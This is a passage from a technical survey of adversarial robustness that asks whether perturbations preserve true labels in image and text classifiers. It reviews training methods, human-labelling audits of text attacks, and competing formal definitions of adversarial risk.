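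This happens because training on the perturbed examples is like training on examples whose class feature is only ±1.5. The classifier then relies more on accidental patterns in the noise. Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect on small subsets of CIFAR-10 with attacks that covered a 2 × 2 patch of each image. On larger subsets adversarial training helped, so a shortage of data probably isn't the main problem on the full dataset. Still, a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show that labels have changed.

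### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

For Addepalli and colleagues, an ideal classifier keeps its answer under label-preserving perturbations and switches to the new true label under label-changing ones. Its answer doesn't matter if people can't assign any class to the perturbed picture. Nobody can label millions of perturbed pictures during training, so their method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, generates each kind of perturbation with an attack that should normally produce it.

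Training works as follows:

1. The bound is 4/255 for the first quarter of training and then rises steadily, reaching 16/255 at the end.
2. Until the bound reaches 12/255, the method treats every perturbation as label-preserving. It trains the network on the labels of unaltered pictures and, as in TRADES, pulls its prediction on each perturbed picture towards its prediction on the original.
3. During the last quarter of training, the method alternates between the two kinds of perturbation from one batch to the next.

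For the label-changing kind, it runs an ordinary gradient attack with a bound of 16/255 or more, and then clips the perturbation to the current bound. This relies on the finding that large perturbations against robust networks tend to resemble another class. The network's target for the clipped picture is a mixture of two of its own predictions:

$$\alpha\, f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, f(x+\hat{\delta})$$

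Here f gives the probability of each class, x is the original image, and δ̂ is the perturbation before clipping. The weight α falls from 1 to 0.8 as the bound rises from 12/255 to 16/255.

For the label-preserving kind, the attack has to fool the network without changing the picture's appearance much. It maximises

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\, x+\delta)$$

where LPIPS measures how differently a network's inner layers respond to two pictures. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 over the same period. The target for these pictures is simply f(x), the prediction on the original.

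Suppose the network gives an unaltered picture of a frog 90% "frog" and 5% "deer", and gives the strongly perturbed version 10% "frog" and 80% "deer". At the end of training, the mixed target is 74% "frog" and 20% "deer". With α at 0.8, "deer" can overtake "frog" in the target only if "frog" led by less than 25 percentage points on the unaltered picture. The method therefore makes the network less certain of the old label but seldom teaches it a new one, so it relaxes the label-preserving assumption but doesn't fully drop it.

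The table compares the method with the strongest earlier one that Addepalli and colleagues tested, a version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights during training. The last column shows results for two attacks that need no gradients, which they chose because the perturbations seemed to leave the true class unchanged even at 16/255.

| Network and training | Unaltered pictures | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Gradient-free attacks, 16/255 |
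|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, TRADES with weight perturbation | 80.5% | 49.9% | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| ResNet-18, oracle-aligned | 80.2% | 50.9% | 22.1% | 29.6% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES with weight perturbation | 85.4% | 56.2% | 23.1% | 30.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10, oracle-aligned | 85.3% | 58.0% | 26.6% | 35.3% |

The gains are 1 to 2 points at a perturbation size of 8/255 and 2 to 4.5 points at 16/255, with almost no loss on unaltered images.

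Much of the improvement over training at a fixed 16/255 comes from the schedule, which raises the bound gradually. A ResNet-18 trained at the fixed bound, without the mixed target or the LPIPS term, reached 71.6% accuracy on unaltered pictures. The schedule raised this to 77.2%, and adding the mixed target and the LPIPS term raised it to 80.2%. Those two additions also lowered accuracy under the gradient attack at 16/255 from 24.9% to 22.7%, which could be a correct response to pictures whose class has changed. But accuracy also fell from 32.0% to 31.2% under Square, one of the two gradient-free attacks that are supposed to preserve the class.

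### The network as its own judge

The mixed target uses the network's own prediction in place of the label people would give. If a perturbation changes that prediction from "frog" to "deer" but people still see a frog, the target wrongly moves towards "deer". Such mistakes could be common, because the robust models that Reznik and colleagues tested often disagreed with people. Giving the original prediction a weight of 0.8 and using the mixed target only late in training both limit the harm.

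The LPIPS term has a similar weakness because it depends on the network being trained. Addepalli and colleagues found that LPIPS could separate the two kinds of perturbation when computed with an adversarially trained network, but not with an ordinary AlexNet. They therefore compute it with a running average of the network in training. But an overly robust network may hardly respond when an attacker redraws a digit. LPIPS would then be small, so the method would treat the redrawn digit as label-preserving and train the network to keep the old label, which could reinforce the invariance-based error.

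They also offer a proof that the attack preserves the label if λ is large enough. The proof assumes that a robust network's internal activations change a lot whenever the true class changes, which is the point in question. The result is also easy to satisfy, since a large enough penalty leaves the image almost unchanged. Matyasko and Chau's adversary critic, by contrast, used real examples of the target class as a reference independent of the classifier.

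None of the reported tests measures the second goal, switching to the new label when people do. All the accuracy figures use original labels, and nobody asked people to label the perturbed pictures. The method's advantage was larger on high-contrast pictures, where a perturbation of a given size is less likely to hide the object or make it look like something else. This suggests that the method helps mostly against label-preserving attacks, but it doesn't show what the network does when the class changes.

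### Keeping perturbations inside the class

Another approach keeps the original label and limits the attack so that the label is more likely to stay correct. Friendly adversarial training, which Jingfeng Zhang, Xilie Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020, stops the attack after the network has misclassified the picture a set number of times, and this number increases during training. A picture near a class boundary therefore gets a smaller perturbation than one far from it.

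In the first table, friendly training at 16/255 reaches 75.3% accuracy on unaltered pictures, ten points more than ordinary adversarial training at the same bound. Its accuracy under attack is about one point higher at 8/255 and four points lower at 16/255. Friendly training can therefore recover some of the clean accuracy without changing any label.

In 2019, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman proposed instance-adaptive adversarial training, which gives each training picture its own limit on perturbation size. They noted that some pictures can change more than others before people classify them differently. Contrast may be one reason. In examples from Addepalli and colleagues, perturbations that leave high-contrast pictures recognisable change the class of low-contrast ones. Many of the house numbers in SVHN have low contrast, and Addepalli's team set the limit for imperceptible changes at 4/255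 for that dataset instead of 8/255.

Friendly training doesn't find the distance at which people would see a different class, because it stops perturbing a picture once the network misclassifies it. If the network is easily fooled on a picture, training uses only a small perturbation, although people may still see the original class under a much larger one. A bound based on human judgements would often be wider for the pictures on which the network most needs training.

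*Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2020) changes the attack's direction instead of its size. An ordinary attack on a frog picture raises the loss for the label "frog". This attack raises the loss for a smoothed label, which gives "frog" a weight of 1 − α and divides α equally among the other classes. Lee, Lee and Lee expect this to direct the perturbation at pixels that matter to all classes, so that it erases less of the frog and adds less of another class, such as a deer. Training then uses the original label.

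The attack follows the gradient of the loss, which pushes each class's score in proportion to the network's probability minus the label's weight. Suppose an image is labeled "frog" and the network gives "frog" 50% and "deer" 30%. An ordinary attack pushes "frog" down with strength 0.5 and "deer" up with strength 0.3. With smoothing at α = 0.3, the pushes are 0.2 and about 0.27. Smoothing thus weakens the push to erase the frog much more than the push to add a deer. If the network gives "frog" 80%, the smoothed attack even pushes "frog" up.

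Lee and colleagues looked for the best value of α at three training bounds, testing every model against attacks at 8/255. The best α was 0 for training at 4/255, 0.2 at 8/255 and 0.4 at 16/255. We would expect this pattern if larger perturbations change the class more often. But a larger α also weakens the training attack, so the results could equally mean that training at 16/255 is too harsh for models tested at 8/255.

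The gains at the usual bound were small. On CIFAR-10, combining the method with TRADES raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 57.3% to 58.2% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 86.0% to 84.6%. Combining it with MART, which gives extra weight to pictures that are hard to classify, raised accuracy under PGD from 58.5% to 59.6% but lowered accuracy under a Carlini–Wagner attack from 53.3% to 51.6%. Lee and colleagues report no results under AutoAttack.

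### Softening the label

A perturbation that makes a picture ambiguous can make its label ambiguous too. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) treat the true label as a distribution, such as 90% "frog" and 10% "deer". They define label noise as the share of training labels that would differ from labels drawn from this distribution. If perturbations lower the probability of the original class from 100% to 90% for every picture, 10% of the labels copied from the original pictures count as wrong. By this measure, a dataset can be noisy even if most people would still give every picture its old label.

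They prove that an attack that follows the gradient of the true class probabilities creates label noise of at least about

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M$$

where q is the average probability that the label of an unaltered picture is right, L limits how fast the true probabilities change, and σ_m and σ_M describe the curvature of those probabilities. For small ε, the guaranteed noise grows with the bound and with the ambiguity of the data. If every original picture is perfectly clear, q is 1 and the formula guarantees no noise at all.

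Dong and colleagues use label noise to explain robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images rises during adversarial training and then falls. To test this, they used an adversarially trained network to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then trained a new network on them normally. The new network overfitted when the perturbations were large. Random noise of up to 80/255 did not cause overfitting, so the effect depended on the perturbation's direction as well as its size.

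Their remedy is to train one network adversarially and use its predictions as labels for a second. The method adjusts the confidence of the first network's prediction on the perturbed picture, then mixes that prediction with the original label. On CIFAR-10, an automatic procedure chose weights of 0.8 for the prediction and 0.2 for the original label. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

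| Labels for perturbed pictures | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the original | 47.4% | 41.4% |
| Softened, with fixed settings from earlier work | 48.8% | 46.3% |
| Softened, with automatic settings | 49.1% | 48.8% |

With these settings, the new label gives "deer" more weight than "frog" whenever the first network scores "deer" more than 25 points above "frog" on the perturbed picture. So the method drops the label-preserving assumption, although it again relies on a network to assess the picture, and that network learned from copied labels.

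Later evidence suggests that the new labels contribute little. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) examined training in which a robust teacher network labels perturbed pictures for a student network. Even on the pictures where the teacher was least certain, its top prediction was the original class more than 94% of the time. Forcing the original class back to the top in the remaining cases made only a marginal difference, though it should have done noticeable harm if changed labels were the main problem. The teacher's labels seem to help mostly by lowering confidence in the original class.

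In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang move labels in the wrong direction. They wanted a network whose loss has small gradients, so they perturb both the picture and the label to raise the loss. Their formula takes some weight from the true class and gives most of it to the classes with the lowest predicted probabilities. Suppose the picture shows a frog, and the network assigns 20% to deer, 5% to cat and 0.1% to truck, the only other classes. Truck would get 79% of the weight removed from "frog", cat 21% and deer almost nothing, so the label would move towards "truck" even as the frog came to look more like a deer.

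Under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 43.4% with copied labels, 53.3% with plain smoothing and 55.3% with these perturbed labels. Softening labels can therefore raise measured robustness even if the new labels don't describe the image any better. But Wang and Zhang relied mainly on gradient attacks, so some of the gain could come from gradient masking. Under attacks at 8/255, their model trained at 4/255 even scored higher than the one trained at 8/255, which is a reason to run a stronger test.

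Researchers still disagree about how to soften labels. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proposes more smoothing for harder examples, since training on them with full confidence reduces robustness. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) found that smoothing hard classes less and easy classes more made robustness more even across classes. The two papers have different aims, and neither sets the amount of smoothing by how often people would relabel the picture. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes that the field has no unified explanation for why softened labels help.

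### Extra classes and adjustable bounds

In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) call it "overstrict" to require a picture and its perturbed version to have the same class. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with four adversarial training methods and found that up to 40% of perturbed test pictures fooled all the networks. They took this as evidence against requiring the same class, but it shows only that the same pictures are hard for all four methods. Most of the pictures that fooled Bartoldson and colleagues' network still fitted their original class.

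One method gives each class a "dummy" partner, so a ten-class network has 20 outputs. Training teaches the network to classify unaltered frog images mainly as "frog" and perturbed ones mainly as "dummy frog". In use, the system converts "dummy frog" back to "frog". It should therefore still answer "frog" when a perturbation has turned the frog into a deer, which means the final answer still relies on the label-preserving assumption.

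Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* that much of the apparent robustness of dummy-class defences came from how attacks define success. AutoAttack searches for a perturbation that makes any other output score higher than "frog", and "dummy frog" is the easiest one to raise. The attack then appears to have succeeded, but the system converts "dummy frog" back to "frog". Yu and colleagues' adaptive attack lowers the "frog" and "dummy frog" scores together. At a perturbation size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it cut the robust accuracy of a leading defence of this kind from 58.61% to 29.52%.

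Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, train one network for several perturbation bounds. The network takes the bound ε as a second input, and a small added module uses it to rescale and shift the network's internal features. During training, ε varies among 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 93.9% accuracy on unaltered images with ε set to 0, and 45.2% under PGD at 8/255 with ε set to 8/255. Ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 gave 84.1% and 43.1%.

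That comparison favors the new network, because it is given the attack's strength, ε. With ε set to 0, its accuracy under attack at 8/255 was only 11.7%. With ε fixed at 8/255 throughout, its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 87.4%, which is a fairer comparison with 84.1%.

A network that is given the perturbation bound could in principle learn to be less confident in the original label as the bound grows. But Hou and Liu train theirs on the original label at every bound, up to 8/255, where most CIFAR-10 pictures still seem to keep their class.

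## What counts as keeping the label in text?

With images, a smaller bound makes it safer to assume that the label stays the same. This doesn't work for text, because the smallest possible edit is one character or one word, and adding "not" can reverse what a review says. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different pieces of text are never indistinguishable. A text attack therefore has to rely on readers giving the changed text the same label, since they can notice the change.

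### Four one-word edits

Suppose a toy classifier labels film reviews by adding up a weight for each word. "Enjoyed" counts +2, "liked" +1, "relished" −1 and "hated" −3, and every other word counts 0. "Relished" has a negative weight because the few training reviews that used it happened to be negative. The classifier labels a review positive if the total is above zero. The original review, "I enjoyed this film", scores +2, so the classifier labels it positive, as people do.

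| Edited review | Score | Classifier's answer | People's answer | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I liked this film | +1 | Positive | Positive | The classifier is still right |
| I relished this film | −1 | Negative | Positive | Sensitivity-based error |
| I never enjoyed this film | +2 | Positive | Negative | Invariance-based error |
| I hated this film | −3 | Negative | Negative | The classifier is right about the new label |

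Each edit adds or replaces one word, so a bound of one word allows all four, and the only smaller bound is zero.

Other measures of distance have the same problem. Many attacks represent each word as a vector, called an embedding, and replace words only with close neighbours. Embeddings are learned from the contexts in which words appear. Opposites can be close neighbours because they appear in similar contexts, as in "the acting was good" and "the acting was bad". Some attacks instead use BERT, a language model from 2018, to suggest words that fit the gap. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, had to use a dictionary to remove opposites from its suggestions, because BERT doesn't distinguish them from synonyms.

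### Same meaning, same label?

Most text attacks are designed to preserve meaning, on the assumption that this also preserves the label. It usually does, but that depends on the task. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the true class.

Changing a word can also alter a text's meaning without changing its label. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) gives an example from natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence says that the weather is great and we should go out and have fun. The second says that we should do something outdoors. Changing "great" to "bad" alters the meaning of the first sentence, but the second still follows from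 it.

In their survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2021) treat preserving a text's meaning and preserving its label as separate properties. They argue that researchers should test models on both label-preserving and label-changing edits.

### What people saw in attacked texts

Morris and colleagues examined two attacks that swap words for supposed synonyms. One, TextFooler, ranks words by their importance to the classifier's output, then replaces them in that order until the prediction changes. In one film review, it turned "riveting" into "baffling" and a "romantic ride" into a "sappy motorbike".

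Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the other attack 2.70, both below 4, which meant "agree". They then made TextFooler stricter by raising the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, requiring the original and altered sentences to be more alike, and adding a grammar checker. The average ratings rose to about 4, but on three sets of reviews the attack's success rate against BERT fell from between 85% and 93% to between 5% and 14%.

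A stricter similarity threshold also rejects good synonyms, which leaves the attack with fewer words to try. A lower success rate therefore doesn't show that most of the original successes were invalid. The ratings are also about meaning, which can change without changing the label. "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction", which is odd, but few readers would call it a complaint.

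In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label a mix of unaltered reviews and reviews altered by nine word-substitution attacks. All the altered reviews had fooled a classifier. People disagreed with the original label on 28.1% of the altered reviews and 11.2% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for roughly 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

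For two attacks that use a language model to suggest replacements, people gave the original label only 55.4% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. For TextFooler the figure was 85.9%, not significantly different from the 88.8% for unaltered reviews. So TextFooler often damages the meaning but usually preserves the sentiment. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found no correlation between the share of words changed and how often people kept the original label, which suggests that limiting the number of edits won't make attacks valid.

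*Adversarial GLUE* ran 14 kinds of attack on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, to build a benchmark of valid adversarial examples. It reports that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled people too. But people never saw most of the generated examples. For word-level attacks on film reviews, automatic filters removed about 78 of every 100 successful attacks, because they didn't also fool two other models or because they changed more than 15% of the words.

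Five people labelled each remaining example, and it stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them chose the original label. The table, calculated from the project's filtering rates, shows what happened to the word-level examples that people judged.

| Task | At least four gave the original label | At least four agreed on another label | Fewer than four agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 47% | 18% | 36% |
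| Inference, large dataset | 29% | 26% | 45% |
| Inference, small dataset | 42% | 26% | 32% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 30% | 18% | 52% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 32% | 31% | 37% |

The second column of figures is the best evidence of label-changing edits. The third is harder to interpret, because people disagree about unaltered texts too. Individual annotators correctly labeled 89% of unaltered film reviews and 80% of unaltered pairs from the large inference dataset. If their errors were independent, at least four out of five would be right about 91% of the time on the reviews and 75% on the pairs. The attacked texts scored 47% and 29%, so the attacks themselves reduced agreement with the original labels.

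These shares may overstate the problem for attacks in general, because the filter kept only examples that fooled three models. Changing the correct answer is one way to make three decent models change their answers.

Training a model to fool a classifier can make it less likely to keep the label. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) fine-tunes a paraphrasing model for this purpose. In a small check on financial texts, the original model kept the label every time. The fine-tuned one fooled the classifier about eight times as often but kept the label in only 59% of cases, and a competing attack kept it in 50%. The paper adds that such rates vary widely between studies because there is no standard way to measure them.

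### Changing the label on purpose

Other researchers test models on edits that change the label. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts, often a dataset's creators, to make small edits to its test examples that would usually change the right answer. A contrast set is an original example together with its edited versions. In one, the claim is that uniforms should be worn at school, and the argument is that uniforms emphasise social divisions. Changing "worn" to "banned" makes the argument support the claim instead of opposing it.

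The experts edited without seeing a model's answers, so that the edits wouldn't target one model's quirks. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of this approach. For most datasets an edit took one to three minutes, so a thousand would take about a working week.

The motive was that datasets have gaps. In one inference dataset, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. A classifier can exploit this gap and still score well on a test set that shares it, much as a digit classifier can rely on the amount of ink.

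Models did worse on the edited examples in all ten datasets, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The table shows the five for which Gardner and colleagues report plain accuracy. The last column gives the share of contrast sets in which the model labeled every example correctly, including the original.

| Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
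| Is a film review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Which of two events came first? | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

Harder examples could also cause such a fall. To check, researchers who hadn't written the edits took the test on four datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, less than the models' scores did on the same datasets.

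The film reviews also allow a rough estimate of the rate of invariance-based errors. BERT got 93.8% of the originals right but got both the original and the edit right in only 77.8% of pairs, so in about 16% of pairs it was right about the original and wrong about the edit. There are only two labels, so if every edit reversed the label, BERT must have kept its old answer in those cases.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used such edits for training as well in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Some workers changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Others added sarcastic quotation marks, or wrote that a fantastic world was "supposed to be" fantastic.

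The table compares BERT with a linear classifier that, like the toy one above, adds up word weights.

| Training reviews | Linear, original tests | Linear, rewritten tests | BERT, original tests | BERT, rewritten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 1,700 originals and their rewrites | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

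The linear classifier trained only on original reviews did no better than guessing on the rewritten ones. It had learned, for example, to associate "horror" with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones. Workers had no reason to remove these words when they reversed the verdict, so "horror" appears about equally often under both labels in the combined data and no longer predicts either. Training on the combined data lowered accuracy on the original reviews by a point or two, compared with training on the same number of originals.

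The drops in accuracy were larger on natural language inference. BERT trained on 500,000 original pairs scored 90.4% on original test pairs and 54.3% on pairs in which workers had rewritten the first sentence. With the total number of pairs again held equal, including rewritten pairs in a much smaller training set raised accuracy on the rewritten test pairs from 44.6% to 64.6% but lowered it on the original ones from 77.8% to 73.5%.

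Some of these gains could come from learning the workers' writing habits. BERT could tell rewritten reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, and the linear classifier trained only on rewrites scored 58.3% on originals. But the combined training also raised BERT's accuracy by about four or five points on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, none of which came from those workers.

Kaushik and colleagues had people vouch for the new labels, which Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training does not do for images. Each review cost 65 cents and took about five minutes.

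BERT is many generations behind current language models, so its scores don't show how often a current model would overlook a "not". The audits of attacks are less dated because they measure people's answers, but the share of invalid examples still depends on the model under attack. If a model is harder to fool with true synonyms, attackers may turn to edits that change the label.

### Fickle and obstinate errors

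Chen and colleagues call sensitivity-based errors fickle and invariance-based errors obstinate. One of their examples is a pair of questions that both ask for the difference between analog and digital systems. BERT classified them as duplicates with 92.2% confidence. When "difference" became "sameness" in one question, its confidence that they were duplicates rose to 97.6%.

One experiment tested whether training against fickle errors makes obstinate errors more common. The synonym attack could replace any number of words, while the antonym attack could replace only one. The table gives results for BERT on a large inference dataset.

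| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pairs | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Adversarial (A2T) | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Random synonyms (SAFER) | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER, which replaces words with random synonyms throughout training, shows the trade-off, including with a second language model and on a dataset of duplicate questions. Chen and colleagues extend the conclusion to standard adversarial training, but their figures for A2T only weakly support this. A2T's antonym results were within two points of those from ordinary training in three of four comparisons and almost nine points better in the fourth. A2T also protected less against synonyms than SAFER did, so the trade-off may appear only when training suppresses fickle errors very strongly.

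Their remedy, Balanced Adversarial Training, uses both kinds of edit. Its more successful version adds this term to the ordinary loss:

$$\max\big(0,\; d(x, x_f) + m - d(x, x_o)\big)$$

Here x_f is the text with synonyms, x_o is the text with an antonym, d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, and m is a margin. Suppose m is 1, the synonym version is 0.1 from the original, and the antonym version is 0.2 from it. The penalty is 0.9. If training changes these distances to 0.05 and 0.8, the penalty falls to 0.25. Using this penalty requires knowing that the antonym version's label differs from the original's, but not what the new label is.

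Chen and colleagues assumed that substituting an antonym changes the label. They chose tasks where it usually should and left out pairs where it probably wouldn't, but they didn't ask people to label the results. When an antonym doesn't change the label, as in the sentence about the weather, the test counts a correct answer as an obstinate error, and the training pushes apart two texts that belong to the same class. The antonyms in training and testing also come from the same dictionary, so the model could do well partly by learning to react to antonyms themselves. Chen and colleagues tested SAFER with edits that add or remove a "not" as well. SAFER training made obstinate errors on these edits more common in the duplicate-question task but had no significant effect in the inference task.

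## How should a threat model be defined if the true class can change?

An attack can change the true class in text, and sometimes in images within the usual bounds. When it can, a threat model that specifies what the attacker may do also has to specify which label the classifier should give after the attack.

### Which label should the answer match?

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the published definitions of a successful attack by what they compare with the classifier's answer. Let f(x) be the answer for an input x, 𝒪(x) the true label, and B(x) the set of inputs that the attacker can reach from x, such as a norm ball. Each definition then gives a risk of the same form:

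$$\Pr_x\big[\text{some } x' \in B(x) \text{ meets the condition for success}\big]$$

| Definition | Condition for success |
|---|---|
| Old label | f(x′) ≠ 𝒪(x) |
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ 𝒪(x′) |
| Wrong for both labels | f(x′) ≠ 𝒪(x) and f(x′) ≠ 𝒪(x′) |
| Unchanged true label | f(x) = 𝒪(x) = 𝒪(x′) ≠ f(x′) |

Robust accuracy is 1 minus the old-label risk. The "unchanged true label" condition comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018), which takes the true label from a reference classifier such as human vision. This condition is stricter than "wrong for both labels" because it excludes inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, which the paper treats as ordinary errors, and all perturbations that change the true class. For example, if an attack turns a horse into a dog and the classifier answers "truck", the answer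 is wrong for both labels, but the condition excludes this case because the true label has changed.

All five conditions agree if the classifier labels every original input correctly and no perturbation changes the true class. Otherwise, they can disagree. For example, suppose each input is a number whose true class is "positive" above 0 and "negative" below it. The test points are 0.1, 0.5, −0.3 and −1, and an attacker can move each by up to 0.4. The table gives the number of successful attacks on three classifiers, which label inputs "positive" above a threshold of 0.2, 0 or −0.35.

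| Definition | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0 (perfect) | Threshold −0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old label | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Prediction change | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Error region | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong for both labels | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Unchanged true label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors without any attack | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.2, the classifier is wrong between 0 and 0.2. If an attacker moves 0.5 to 0.15, the classifier predicts "negative" although the number is still positive, and every definition counts this as a success. If the attacker moves −0.3 to 0.05, the true class becomes positive but the classifier still predicts "negative". Only the error-region definition counts this invariance-based error as a success. The classifier also gets 0.1 wrong. Moving it to 0.3 corrects the prediction, but the prediction-change definition still counts the move as a successful attack.

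The perfect classifier also has two failures under the old-label definition, because the attacker can push 0.1 and −0.3 across zero, where the classifier correctly changes its answer. It therefore gets the same standard count as the classifier with a threshold of 0.2. The classifier with a threshold of −0.35 scores better than the perfect one, even though it gets −0.3 wrong without any attack.

Theorists still use this kind of risk. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) counts an error whenever an attacker can push a point into the opposite class, and calls a classifier that minimises this risk an "adversarial Bayes classifier". On the four points above, the best threshold by the old-label count lies between −0.6 and −0.3, so such a classifier need not be the most accurate.

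### How much the definitions can differ

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition, which they compared with the others on a simple learning problem. Each input is a string of random bits, and the true rule labels it "yes" if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true rule uses 3 bits, and a learning algorithm has learned a stricter rule that requires those 3 and 17 more to be 1.

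In a typical input, about 10 of those 20 bits are 0, so an attacker has to flip about 10 to change the learned rule's answer to "yes". Making the rule wrong takes only 1.5 flips on average, because the attacker just has to set the 3 bits that matter to 1. The right answer is then "yes", but the learned rule still gives "no" because some of the other 17 bits are 0. The average number of flips needed is 10 under the prediction-change definition, about 8.9 under the old-label definition and about 1.5 under the error-region definition. The rule appears robust mostly because it fails to respond when the true class changes, as with the digit classifiers that ignored redrawn strokes.

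The error-region definition doesn't make robustness easy to achieve, either. Diochnos and colleagues proved that, for inputs made of n random bits, an attacker can raise any classifier's error rate from 1% to 50% by flipping about 1.17√n bits. For 10,000 bits, that is 117, or just over 1% of the input. Photographs aren't made of random bits, so the result doesn't directly apply to them.

Suggala and colleagues used their own definition to argue that accuracy and robustness do not conflict. They considered training that minimises the ordinary error rate plus λ times the adversarial risk. They proved that if the reference classifier is as accurate as possible and training can choose any function, the resulting classifier is also as accurate as possible for any λ. With the standard old-label definition, their proof also requires that inputs within ε of a change in the true class have probability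 zero. In this setting, the standard definition therefore creates no trade-off when the label-preserving assumption holds.

The theorem assumes unlimited data. Real networks learn from limited data, and Clarysse and colleagues found that adversarial training can then reduce accuracy under attack even if every label stays correct. Suggala's definition also doesn't count invariance-based errors. Under it, a classifier that recognises a redrawn digit has the same risk as one that doesn't, so measuring both kinds of error requires the error-region definition or a separate test.

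### When only the probabilities change

A perturbation can make a picture less clear without giving it a new class. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, wanted a robust classifier's confidence to follow such changes. Like Dong and colleagues, they treat the true label as a distribution, p(y|x). They write the usual training objective as

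$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

where p_θ is the classifier's prediction, and the KL divergence measures how badly the prediction fits the true distribution. Their self-consistent robust error changes one symbol:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x')\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the only classes are "frog" and "deer", and a perturbation lowers both the true probability of "frog" and the classifier's prediction from 90% to 60%. The usual objective gives a penalty of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23, even though the prediction is exactly right. The self-consistent error gives no penalty. Under the usual objective, the true distribution isn't the most robust predictor of itself, which Pang and colleagues call a paradox.

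Training can't minimise the new error directly, because doing so requires knowing how the true probabilities change with every pixel. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate this with generative methods, but the estimates were too noisy. They found a way round the problem by replacing the KL divergence with a proper distance, one that obeys the triangle inequality. If R_old is the usual error measured with that distance and R_self is the self-consistent one, then

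$$|R_{\text{old}} - C| \;\le\; R_{\text{self}} \;\le\; R_{\text{old}} + C$$

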